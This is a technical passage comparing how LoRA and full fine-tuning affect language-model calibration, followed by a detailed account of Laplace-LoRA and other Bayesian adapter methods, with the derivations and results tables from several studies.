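The update $\Delta W$ has rank one and gives $v^\top (W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = s\, v^\top W_0 x$, which multiplies the margin of every input by $s$. Even a rank-1 adapter could therefore make this model as overconfident as the training objective favors.

LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices get an adapter. The original LoRA paper adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) say in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that the best practice is now to adapt all the matrices in each transformer layer. Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learned less well than adapters on the feedforward layers, even with about the same number of trainable parameters (0.25 against 0.24 billion). He and colleagues adapted only attention weights, which may be one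 reason their LoRA models underfitted.

### Two opposed expectations

LoRA restricts the update, which may make a model forget less and so help it keep its calibration. However, a kernel analysis by Tomihari and Sato suggests that LoRA learns much like full fine-tuning, only at a different rate.

Their argument is simplest for a linear feature layer. In full fine-tuning, a small training step on an input $x_i$ changes the features of another input $x$ in proportion to $x \cdot x_i$. With LoRA, only $B$ changes at first, so the effect is proportional to $(Ax) \cdot (Ax_i)$. If the entries of $A$ are random with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of this product is $\sigma^2 r\,(x \cdot x_i)$. The part of the kernel that describes learning in the features, $F$, therefore satisfies

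$$F_{\text{LoRA}} \approx \sigma^2 r\, F_{\text{full}}$$

The part that describes learning in the head is the same for both methods. (Tomihari and Sato leave out the factor $\alpha/r$.)

If this approximation held throughout training, LoRA would change the features in the same directions as full fine-tuning, and a higher learning rate could make up for the smaller kernel. But a higher rate would also make the head train faster unless the head had its own rate, so the two methods wouldn't follow exactly the same path.

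The formal guarantee is vacuous at the ranks most people use. It keeps the approximation error within a bound proportional to $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1 - 4\exp(-(\epsilon^2 - \epsilon^3)\,r/4)$, where $r$ is the rank. This expression is largest at $\epsilon = 2/3$, and even there it is negative for every rank below 38. The guarantee also covers only a linear network and a single pass of training.

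Measurements on RoBERTa support the idea better than the proof does. On CB, the small sentence-pair dataset, Tomihari and Sato found that the feature part of the kernel was about 600 times smaller for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. The two were otherwise similar, with ranks of 500 and 608 and singular values that decayed in much the same way. However, these kernels describe the start of training, and the two methods could still diverge later.

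### Different weights, less forgetting

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce different weights. They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions were still close to the pretrained ones. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the pretrained ones, which the researchers call "intruder dimensions". In Llama 2 7B, these appeared at ranks up to 256, but at rank 2,048, LoRA on maths data looked much like full fine-tuning.

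One study measured forgetting in RoBERTa by computing the model's loss on a sample of its pretraining text. LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, at about the same task accuracy. Lower task accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain why LoRA causes less forgetting.

LoRA's advantage depends on the settings, though. At high learning rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also increased forgetting, without changing task accuracy.

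Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether the new directions cause the forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths with rank 256, they shrank the strongest of these directions in each matrix to 30% of its size. This reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%.

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting in Llama 2 7B as the average accuracy on three common-sense and science benchmarks after training on code or maths. These are some of their results, in percent:

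| Training data | LoRA | LoRA rank | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | 50.9 | 64 | 41.4 |
| Code, continued pretraining | 61.7 | 256 | 54.5 |
| Maths instructions | 56.7 | 256 | 55.9 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 61.6 | 256 | 61.3 |

LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but barely less when trained on maths. With code instructions, the rank-256 LoRA model solved about 50% of programming problems, as many as the fully fine-tuned model, and still forgot less. With maths instructions, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

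Neither study measured calibration, and equal task accuracy doesn't imply equal logit scale.

### Training on what the model already knows

*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (May 2025) found that fine-tuning on familiar data makes language models overconfident. It measured calibration after both low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning, on in-distribution and shifted questions.

The experiment separated familiar examples from new ones by testing the model on each training question with ten prompts, each with a different set of worked examples. A question counted as known if the model's top answer was right every time, and as unknown if none of its answers, including randomly sampled ones, was right. The training sets were all the same size but ranged from entirely unknown questions to entirely known ones.

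Llama 3 8B, trained with LoRA on OpenBookQA (elementary science questions), became worse calibrated as the share of known examples grew. The effect appeared on OpenBookQA and on two shifted datasets, and was visible even when one-fifth of the examples were known. Three other models showed the same pattern.

The training curves suggest why. With known examples, accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps while confidence kept growing. Eventually, even the wrong answers had an average confidence above 85%. With unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together.

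Logit growth would explain this, because the model classifies known examples correctly from the start and unknown ones only after it has learned them. This explanation doesn't depend on which weights the developer trains, and the pattern also appeared under full fine-tuning on two datasets.

The paper's remedy, CogCalib, penalises confidence only on known examples. An example counts as known if its current loss is below a threshold, which CogCalib updates during training. Applying the penalty to both known and unknown examples reduced accuracy.

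### Plain LoRA against plain full fine-tuning

The same paper reports results for both methods without CogCalib but doesn't compare them directly. Only ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, has in-distribution results for both. For the shifted tests below, the LoRA model was trained on OpenBookQA and the fully fine-tuned model on ARC-Challenge. "Sum" is accuracy plus ECE, the highest average confidence the model could have had.

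| Llama 3 8B, test questions | LoRA accuracy (%) | LoRA ECE | LoRA sum | Full accuracy (%) | Full ECE | Full sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (ID) | 81.40 | 16.50 | 97.90 | 66.81 | 29.84 | 96.65 |
| ARC-Easy (shifted) | 84.10 | 13.50 | 97.60 | 74.87 | 22.63 | 97.50 |
| Business (shifted) | 79.20 | 18.40 | 97.60 | 72.31 | 22.29 | 94.60 |
| History (shifted) | 77.63 | 19.22 | 96.85 | 64.52 | 30.29 | 94.81 |
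| Psychology (shifted) | 73.47 | 23.38 | 96.85 | 55.57 | 40.19 | 95.76 |

LoRA's ECE is lower in every row, but the sum of its accuracy and ECE is slightly higher. If both models were overconfident across the whole range, which is likely with errors this large, that sum equals mean confidence. LoRA was then at least as confident as full fine-tuning, and its ECE was lower because it was right more often. On ARC-Challenge, LoRA's ECE is 13.3 points lower and its accuracy is 14.6 points higher.

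LoRA's confidence also barely changed under the shift. On OpenBookQA, its in-distribution test, accuracy was 84.8% and the sum was 96.0. On psychology questions, accuracy was 11 points lower, but the sum was no lower.

Other base models trained the same way had very different calibration errors. On psychology questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 30.4 for Llama 2 13B. Most of the difference comes from accuracy, which was 83.3% for Qwen and 63.6% for Llama.

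The full fine-tuning run also seems to have gone badly. The fully fine-tuned model scored only 66.8% on ARC-Challenge after training on it, while the LoRA model trained on OpenBookQA scored 79.1% on ARC-Challenge. The two methods used different learning rates, batch sizes and schedules, and the paper doesn't give the number of epochs. All the models had already been instruction-tuned, and the paper reports no ECE from before fine-tuning, so the strict test isn't possible.

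Changing the loss affected calibration about as much as changing the fine-tuning method. The version of CogCalib that rewards less concentrated probabilities reduced the fully fine-tuned model's ECE on ARC-Challenge from 29.8 points to 8.7. This was about half of plain LoRA's 16.5, even though the fully fine-tuned model was still 11 points less accurate.

*HypeLoRA* provides a cleaner comparison, but only on ID data. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on tasks from the GLUE benchmark. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, full fine-tuning reached 92.6% accuracy with an ECE of 7.2 points, and LoRA reached 93.1% with an ECE of 3.6 points. The fully fine-tuned model was therefore nearly certain of every answer, while the LoRA model was less confident at almost the same accuracy.

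LoRA's advantage didn't hold on every task. These are the ECEs on the other two-class tasks:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 10.4 | 12.4 |

Most of these gaps are within the variation between runs. On RTE, LoRA had a higher ECE than full fine-tuning, whereas Tomihari and Sato found that its ECE was 9 points lower with the smaller RoBERTa. The result can therefore depend on the model and the training recipe, even on the same dataset.

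### Adapters against prompt tuning in federated CLIP

Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, found that LoRA protected calibration better than prompt tuning in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server averages their updates, so nobody has to share the data. Prompt tuning trains only a few input vectors, fewer parameters than LoRA, so the result suggests that training fewer parameters is not enough to protect calibration.

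Singha and colleagues compared several kinds of prompt tuning with five ways of adapting CLIP's image and text networks. AdaptFormer, LoRA and DoRA gave the best combinations of accuracy and calibration. AdaptFormer adds small modules, and DoRA is a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LoRA and DoRA kept a lower ECE than prompt tuning across a range of temperatures, which suggests that logit scale alone doesn't explain their advantage.

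Federated training itself seemed to cause much of the miscalibration. For CoOp, a common form of prompt tuning, ECE on CIFAR-100 was 1.9 points after ordinary training and 9.3 after federated training. Some of this increase may come from how ECE was calculated, because Singha and colleagues computed it separately for each client and then averaged the results. With 10,000 test images and 100 clients, each client would have about 100 predictions, few enough for chance to raise the ECE noticeably.

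The study doesn't include full fine-tuning among its five methods, so it can't show whether LoRA preserves calibration better than training all the weights does. It does show that training the fewest parameters doesn't always give the best calibration.

### Learning rate, rank, training length and dataset size

Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about 10 times that of full fine-tuning. According to its *lora primer*, people often keep the old rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA. Comparing the two methods at the same rate therefore tends to undertrain the LoRA model, which lowers its confidence.

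Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used one rate for both methods on purpose, to isolate the effect of rank. RoBERTa had an average confidence of 96% after full fine-tuning and 76% after LoRA at rank 4. But its accuracy on held-out examples, many of which human annotators disagreed about, was 66.7% and 54.1%. LoRA had clearly learned less of the task, so its lower confidence isn't good evidence of better calibration. (Steele reports a much lower ECE for full fine-tuning, 1.8 points against about 15, but apparently on training examples. With 96% confidence and 66.7% accuracy, the ECE would be at least 29 points.)

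Rank had a similar effect on accuracy in Steele's experiments. Accuracy rose from 44.6% at rank 1 to 60.7% at rank 16, then stayed about the same at rank 32. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that rank had a smaller effect. High-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning, and low-rank LoRA did too until the adapter ran out of capacity.

Rank probably also affects calibration, since Chen and colleagues found that larger adapters were more confident, but restricting an adapter further doesn't reliably improve calibration. *HypeLoRA* tested adapters in which a second network generated the entries of $A$ and $B$, and then versions with $A$ fixed at random values. Fixing $A$ gave the best calibration with one type of generator, but with the other it raised ECE from 11.6 to 13.0 points on CoLA and from 3.7 to 4.7 on SST-2, and reduced accuracy.

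Comparing the two methods after equal numbers of epochs isn't fair either, since Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA typically needs longer training. Zhu and colleagues found that extra epochs harmed LLaMA-7B's calibration less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This could mean that LoRA resists overconfidence, or that the LoRA model hadn't yet trained long enough to become as overconfident.

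The best evidence on dataset size comes from *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, which has training sets of 580 and 2,258 WinoGrande questions and uses the same 1,267 test questions for both. Each question asks what an ambiguous word refers to. With LoRA, the larger training set raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 78.0% to 84.5% and lowered its ECE from 20.5 points to 14.8. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose slightly more, but its ECE hardly changed (17.0 and 16.6 points), because its confidence apparently rose about as much as its accuracy. More data therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration, even when it improves accuracy.

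Comparing the two methods at the same training loss would control for most of these differences, but no study seems to have measured calibration that way. Shuttleworth and colleagues matched task accuracy and measured forgetting. Thinking Machines found nearly identical loss curves for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, which suggests that the comparison is feasible. Those models trained for only one epoch, so each example was new to them when its loss was computed. The training loss was therefore close to the NLL on new ID data, and LoRA had no general advantage there. Two models with the same training loss could still differ in confidence under shift, and only a test on shifted data can show whether they do.

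## Laplace-approximated adapters on Llama 2 7B

LoRA can leave a language model badly overconfident, as it did with Llama 3 8B. Laplace-LoRA is meant to correct this after training by averaging the model's predictions over other adapter weights that would fit the training data about as well. When Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 7B, it lowered LoRA's calibration error on six shifted question sets by 10 to 18 points.

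### A distribution over adapter weights

Let $\theta$ be the vector of all adapter weights, about 6 million in this experiment. Ordinary training produces a single value, $\hat\theta$. A Bayesian method instead gives every value of $\theta$ a probability in light of the training data $D$:

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,P(\theta), \qquad P(\theta) = \mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1} I)$$

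The likelihood $P(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct training answers. The prior $P(\theta)$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. An adapter with all weights at zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so the prior favours models close to it.

Nobody can compute the posterior $P(\theta \mid D)$ exactly for a network of this size. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its highest point (the mode), which Yang and colleagues take to be the trained adapter. At a mode the first derivatives are zero, so a second-order expansion gives

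$$\log P(\theta \mid D) \approx \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad H = -\nabla^2 \log P(D \mid \hat\theta) + \lambda I$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with covariance $H^{-1}$. In a deep network, $H$ may have negative eigenvalues, which would mean negative variances. Yang and colleagues therefore replace the second derivatives with the Fisher information $F$, which never has negative eigenvalues:

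$$F = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x_n, \hat\theta)^\top\big], \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

(The paper prints the covariance with a sign error and the Fisher information without the logarithm.)

$F$ is large in directions where a small change to the weights would change the model's predictions on the training examples. If $\lambda = 1$ and $F$ is 99 in one direction and 0 in another, the variance is $1/100 = 0.01$ in the first and 1 in the second, where only the prior limits the weights.

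Strictly, the trained adapter isn't the mode of this posterior, because Yang and colleagues trained it without weight decay. Training therefore maximised only the likelihood, and they added the prior afterwards.

### Storing the covariance

A full covariance matrix for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between different adapter matrices, but the remaining covariance matrices are still too large. One rank-8 matrix $A$ with 4,096 inputs has 32,768 weights, so its covariance matrix has about a billion entries.

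The next step uses the structure of a linear layer. If the layer's input is $a$ and the gradient of the log-probability with respect to its output is $g$, then the gradient for its weights is $g a^\top$. The layer's part of the Fisher information is therefore a sum of Kronecker products, $(aa^\top) \otimes (gg^\top)$. The Kronecker-factored approximation replaces the average of these products with the product of the averages:

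$$F_\ell \approx \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_n a_n a_n^\top\Big) \otimes \Big(\sum_n \mathbb{E}\,[g_n g_n^\top]\Big)$$

For $A$, this leaves a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix for the inputs and an 8 × 8 matrix for the gradients. For $B$, which has 8 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the sizes are reversed. The larger factor has 16.8 million entries, as many as the pretrained weight matrix, so storing it would cancel LoRA's memory saving.

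Yang and colleagues therefore approximate the larger factor too, as a 4,096 × 10 matrix times its transpose, without ever computing the full factor. The code adds each new vector as an eleventh column, then uses a singular value decomposition to keep the ten strongest directions. The approximation treats any direction outside those ten as having no training data, so its variance returns to the prior value of $1/\lambda$, which can overstate the uncertainty.

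A Laplace approximation that ignores all correlations between weights takes less compute, but with $\lambda$ chosen on the training data, it gave Llama 2 a higher ECE than plain LoRA on three of the six tasks Yang and colleagues used.

### From uncertain weights to lower confidence

To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA treats the logits as a linear function of the weights near $\hat\theta$:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

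where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the adapter weights. A linear function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, so

$$f_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\, \Lambda(x)\big), \qquad \Lambda(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$$

The method then draws many sets of logits from this distribution, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit margin has mean 4 and variance 9. The trained adapter alone would give 98% confidence. A draw above 4 raises this by less than 2 percentage points, but a draw of 1 gives 73% and a draw of −2 gives 12%. The average over all draws is 87%.

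| Mean margin | Confidence at variance 0 | At variance 9 | At variance 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 72% | 63% |
| 4 | 98% | 87% | 74% |

At a variance of 9, averaging has almost the same effect as dividing either margin by about 2.1. If the variance were the same for every input, Laplace-LoRA would therefore do little more than temperature scaling. Any advantage over it under shift must come from larger variances on unfamiliar inputs.

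Correlations between logits affect the confidence. If two logits each have a variance of 10 and their covariance is 5.5, the margin between them has a variance of $10 + 10 - 2 \times 5.5 = 9$. Ignoring the covariance would give a variance of 20 and lower the confidence to 80%. Yang and colleagues tried two closed-form approximations that leave out the covariances, and both did considerably worse than sampling.

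### Choosing λ from the training data

The variance that remains where there are no data depends on $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training answers averaged over the prior. Under the Laplace approximation,

$$\log P(D) \approx \log P(D \mid \hat\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log\det\big(I + F/\lambda\big)$$

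A large $\lambda$ makes the trained adapter improbable under the prior, which increases the penalty in the second term. A small $\lambda$ spreads the prior over many adapters that fit the data badly, which increases the penalty in the third. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = \lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2 \Big/ \sum_i \frac{f_i}{f_i + \lambda}$$

where $f_i$ are the eigenvalues of $F$. The sum roughly counts the directions in which the data constrain the weights more than the prior does. The prior variance is therefore large when the adapter's weights are large and the data constrain few directions.

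This choice requires no held-out data, unlike temperature scaling. That helps when the dataset is small, because every example held out for calibration is one fewer for training.

### When the variance grows on unfamiliar inputs

In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$, the weights had a variance of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in the other. If an input's margin has a gradient of length 3 along the first direction, the margin's variance is $9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$. If another input's gradient has the same length but lies along the second direction, the variance is 9. With a mean margin of 4 for both inputs, the model is 98% confident about the first but only 87% about the second.

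An unfamiliar question may depend on weights that the training data barely constrained, just as the test point in the two-layer linear network depended on a feature weight that received no gradient. Laplace-LoRA can then lower the model's confidence in a wrong output, though it doesn't correct the output.

The variance can also stay small on an unfamiliar input. A question about law may depend on adapter directions that the science questions used for training have already constrained. The method also treats the pretrained weights as known exactly. If Llama 2 performs poorly on contract law, that weakness adds no variance unless it affects the gradient with respect to the adapter weights.

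Training confidence also affects the variance. With two classes, each training example adds $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of its margin gradient to $F$, where $p$ is the model's probability for either class. This factor is 0.106 at 88% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. A model that is nearly certain about its training examples therefore has a small $F$ and a broad distribution over weights. As a result, Laplace-LoRA can lower confidence sharply after heavy training, on familiar and unfamiliar test inputs alike.

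### Results on shifted questions

Yang and colleagues trained adapters on OpenBookQA, a set of 4,957 elementary science questions. They adapted the query and value matrices and the output layer, and measured calibration after 5,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They tested the adapters under a smaller shift with school science questions from ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, and under a larger shift with four groups of MMLU subjects.

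| Test data | LoRA accuracy (%) | Laplace accuracy (%) | LoRA ECE | Laplace ECE, output layer only | Laplace ECE, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (ID) | 78.7 | 78.9 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 69.2 | 22.2 | 21.3 | 8.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 6.2 |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 45.1 | 34.2 | 30.3 | 15.8 |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 25.5 |
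| Law | 37.4 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 24.7 |
| Health | 48.3 | 49.1 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 17.9 |

(The accuracies in the third column are for Laplace on all layers.)

Laplace-LoRA more than halved ECE on both ARC sets and on computer science, but lowered it by only 30% on law. Accuracy hardly changed on most sets, so the improvement came almost entirely from changes in confidence. The paper gives a standard deviation of zero for every Laplace result on shifted data, which suggests a single run. Some of the accuracy differences in computer science and engineering may therefore be due to chance.

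Other methods that average predictions improved calibration less. On ARC-Challenge, ECE was 21.4 points with Monte Carlo dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the adapter at prediction time), 18.5 with an ensemble of three separately trained adapters and 17.7 with an ensemble of three checkpoints from one run. On law, ECE was between 32 and 34 points for all three methods. The ensemble members learn from the same examples with the same loss, so they probably become overconfident about many of the same answers.

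Even with Laplace-LoRA, the model was far too confident on the larger shift. On law it was right 37% of the time, and its average confidence was about 62% if it was overconfident throughout. Its NLL was 1.74 on law, 1.58 on engineering and 1.50 on health, all worse than the 1.39 it would have scored by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%. Plain LoRA did worse still, with an NLL above 2 on all three.

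If both models were overconfident throughout, Laplace-LoRA lowered average confidence by about 9 points on OpenBookQA and 15 on the MMLU subjects (computer science, engineering and health). The larger drop could mean that the variance grew under shift, but a constant variance could produce a similar pattern because the model was already less confident on the MMLU subjects. In the table of margins above, a variance of 9 lowers 98% confidence by 11 points and 88% confidence by 16.

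### Against temperature scaling

A better test is whether Laplace-LoRA's lead over temperature scaling widens under shift. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues held out 20% of the training examples and used them to fit either the temperature or $\lambda$. They also used these examples to choose when to stop training. These are the resulting ECEs:

| Test data | LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace, output layer only | Laplace, all layers |
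|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ID, one adapter per task** | | | | |
| WinoGrande, small | 30.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| **Shifted, trained on OpenBookQA** | | | | |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
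| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| Law | 28.4 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Health | 23.2 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |

On ID data, Laplace-LoRA on all layers had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks. The differences in NLL were small, between 0.01 and 0.05.

The Laplace approximation's lead over temperature scaling didn't widen under shift. It was 3.7 points on OpenBookQA itself and 3 to 4 points on the two ARC sets, but averaged 1 point over the four MMLU groups. Temperature scaling did slightly better on two of those groups, law and health, though its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 6 points on MMLU. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that input-dependent variance helps under a large shift.

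Plain LoRA also did much better in this comparison than in the main experiment. Its ECE on ARC-Challenge after training on OpenBookQA was 12.2 points, compared with 22.2 after 5,000 steps on the full training set. Choosing the checkpoint on held-out data probably explains most of this difference. If so, much of the improvement in the main experiment comes from undoing the effects of overtraining.

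The method of choosing $\lambda$ mattered even more for the output-layer version. With $\lambda$ chosen by marginal likelihood, it barely improved on plain LoRA, but with $\lambda$ tuned on held-out data, it was the best calibrated of the four on every MMLU group. Yang and colleagues traced this to the lower layers, which produce nearly all the variance in the logits in the version that covers all layers. Choosing $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood therefore gives the output layer little variance of its own, whereas tuning on held-out data can lower $\lambda$ until the logits vary enough.

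They point out that the resulting distribution is very different from what Bayesian inference would give. Its ECE on law was nevertheless 15.7 points, compared with 23.9 for the version closer to the theory. Good calibration here seems to depend more on getting the total variance right than on attributing it to the correct source.

### Mistral and RoBERTa

The results on other base models are less consistent. On Mistral 7B, Laplace-LoRA lowered ID calibration error on four of six tasks but raised it from 16.1 points to 21.8 on ARC-Challenge and from 8.5 to 21.6 on ARC-Easy. On ARC-Easy the model was right 89.4% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 10.6 of the 21.6 points, and the rest must be underconfidence. NLL still fell on both tasks, because lower confidence reduces the loss on each wrong answer.

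On RoBERTa-base, without held-out data, Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than plain LoRA on all six classification tasks, but either dropout or the checkpoint ensemble had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on five of them. On RTE, a small sentence-pair dataset, ECE was 20.9 points for LoRA, 12.4 for Laplace-LoRA and 8.5 for the checkpoint ensemble. Setting $\lambda$ with held-out data lowered Laplace-LoRA's ECE to 2.7.

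### No comparison with the pretrained model

Yang and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning or Llama 2 without an adapter, so their results cannot be used for either the weak test or the strict one. The results show that Laplace-LoRA can correct much of LoRA's overconfidence, but they do not show that it preserves the pretrained model's calibration.

Results from newer models suggest that Laplace-LoRA would fail the strict test. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECEs of 4.0 to 10.3 points for six pretrained models on MMLU, whereas Laplace-LoRA's were 12.8 to 25.5 on four groups of MMLU subjects. But the models, questions and versions of ECE all differ, so the comparison is rough.

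*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of Bayesian or ensemble adapter with simpler baselines, and included a few results from before fine-tuning. On WinoGrande, Qwen3 8B started with 51% accuracy and an NLL of 1.66, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a 50% probability. LoRA training on 640 examples raised accuracy to 76% but also raised NLL to 2.61. Laplace-LoRA had the same accuracy and an NLL of 0.61.

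In this case, Laplace-LoRA clearly improved on the pretrained model, which was badly overconfident. Pretrained models are therefore not necessarily well calibrated on every task. However, these results are in-distribution and don't include the pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE).

### Other ways to represent uncertainty about an adapter

Laplace-LoRA takes a finished adapter and estimates the uncertainty around it. BLoB learns the uncertainty during training instead. It gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a standard deviation, keeps $B$ as ordinary weights, and samples a new $A$ at each step:

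$$W = W_0 + B\,(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

BLoB's loss penalizes moving the distribution of $A$ away from a standard Gaussian, so BLoB changes which adapter the model learns as well as how confident its predictions are. ScalaBL is similar but adds random variation only to a vector of $r$ numbers between $B$ and $A$, so a rank-8 adapter needs eight standard deviations per matrix.

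Training-free Bayesianization also starts from a finished adapter, but it computes no Fisher information. It adds Gaussian noise to $A$ and searches for the largest noise level that hardly changes the loss on a reference dataset. Samplawski and colleagues used the training set as the reference dataset and allowed the loss to change by 0.3%. Because the search limits the noise by its effect on familiar data, it does not ensure the right amount of uncertainty on shifted data.

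*Bayesian-LoRA* learns a distribution over a small matrix for each of the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$, and projects samples up to their full size. A normalising flow, an invertible network that reshapes a simple distribution, lets the learned distribution be non-Gaussian. If the learned distribution's variance shrinks to zero, the method becomes a deterministic low-rank update like LoRA's. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as with LoRA, and the method adds about 0.42 million parameters.

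*Bayesian-LoRA* reports reductions of up to 84% in ECE and 76% in NLL across models from 7 to 30 billion parameters, with competitive accuracy on ID and OOD data. These are the largest reductions, so they don't show the method's typical improvement under shift. The method also trains with label smoothing, which reduces overconfidence even in non-Bayesian models. Isolating the effect of the Bayesian part would require baselines with the same smoothing.

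### Where Laplace-LoRA ranks on newer models

Samplawski and colleagues repeated the shift from OpenBookQA to MMLU with five Qwen3 models and a corrected version of the MMLU questions. Averaging their results over five subjects (biology, computer science, chemistry, maths and physics) gives these OOD ECEs:

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 30.6 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
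| Ensemble of ten adapters | 26.0 | 23.3 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 22.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 14.4 |
| BLoB | 13.7 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| ScalaBL | 14.8 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Training-free Bayesianization | 21.2 | 15.8 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 15.2 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest average at 8 billion parameters, close to the size Yang and colleagues used, but several other methods did better on the two smallest models and on the largest. Across all five sizes, it averaged about 15.5 points, the same as BLoB. Temperature scaling had the lowest average, at 12.7 points, followed by ScalaBL at 13.5. Even at 8 billion parameters, temperature scaling had a lower average NLL than Laplace-LoRA (0.77 against 0.81). The smaller gaps in the table mean little, because results on a single subject varied by up to 5 or 6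 points between runs.

On the larger models, Laplace-LoRA improved calibration OOD but worsened it on ID data. On the 14B model, it lowered average ECE under shift from 20.8 points to 14.4 but raised ECE on OpenBookQA from 4.6 to 15.2. It also raised ECE on biology, the subject where the model was most accurate, from 10.4 to 15.9. Lowering confidence on nearly every question would have this effect, since it reduces ECE where a model is often wrong and increases it where the model is usually right.

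Samplawski and colleagues found extreme underconfidence when they trained and tested on the same ARC-Easy questions. Laplace-LoRA's ECE rose steadily with model size, from 5.0 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 40.8 at 14 billion, while plain LoRA's fell from 16.8 to 1.7. The 14B model with Laplace-LoRA was right 97% of the time but only about 60% confident. This may be explained by the Fisher information $F$, since the larger models were probably close to certain about their training examples, which makes $F$ small and the distribution over weights too broad. The same thing may have happened with Mistral.

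The benchmark's test on corrupted medical images gave similar results. Under strong noise, LoRA was still confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free Bayesianization were much less certain. But temperature scaling again did about as well, although it cannot respond specifically to the noise.

Another weakness is memory use. Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory for prediction than any other method, and that the gap widened with model size. Yang and colleagues measured only a small overhead, 8.84 gigabytes instead of 8.59 on OpenBookQA, but their figures cover fine-tuning and the collection of the Kronecker factors. Prediction also needs the derivatives of every answer's logit with respect to all the adapter weights.

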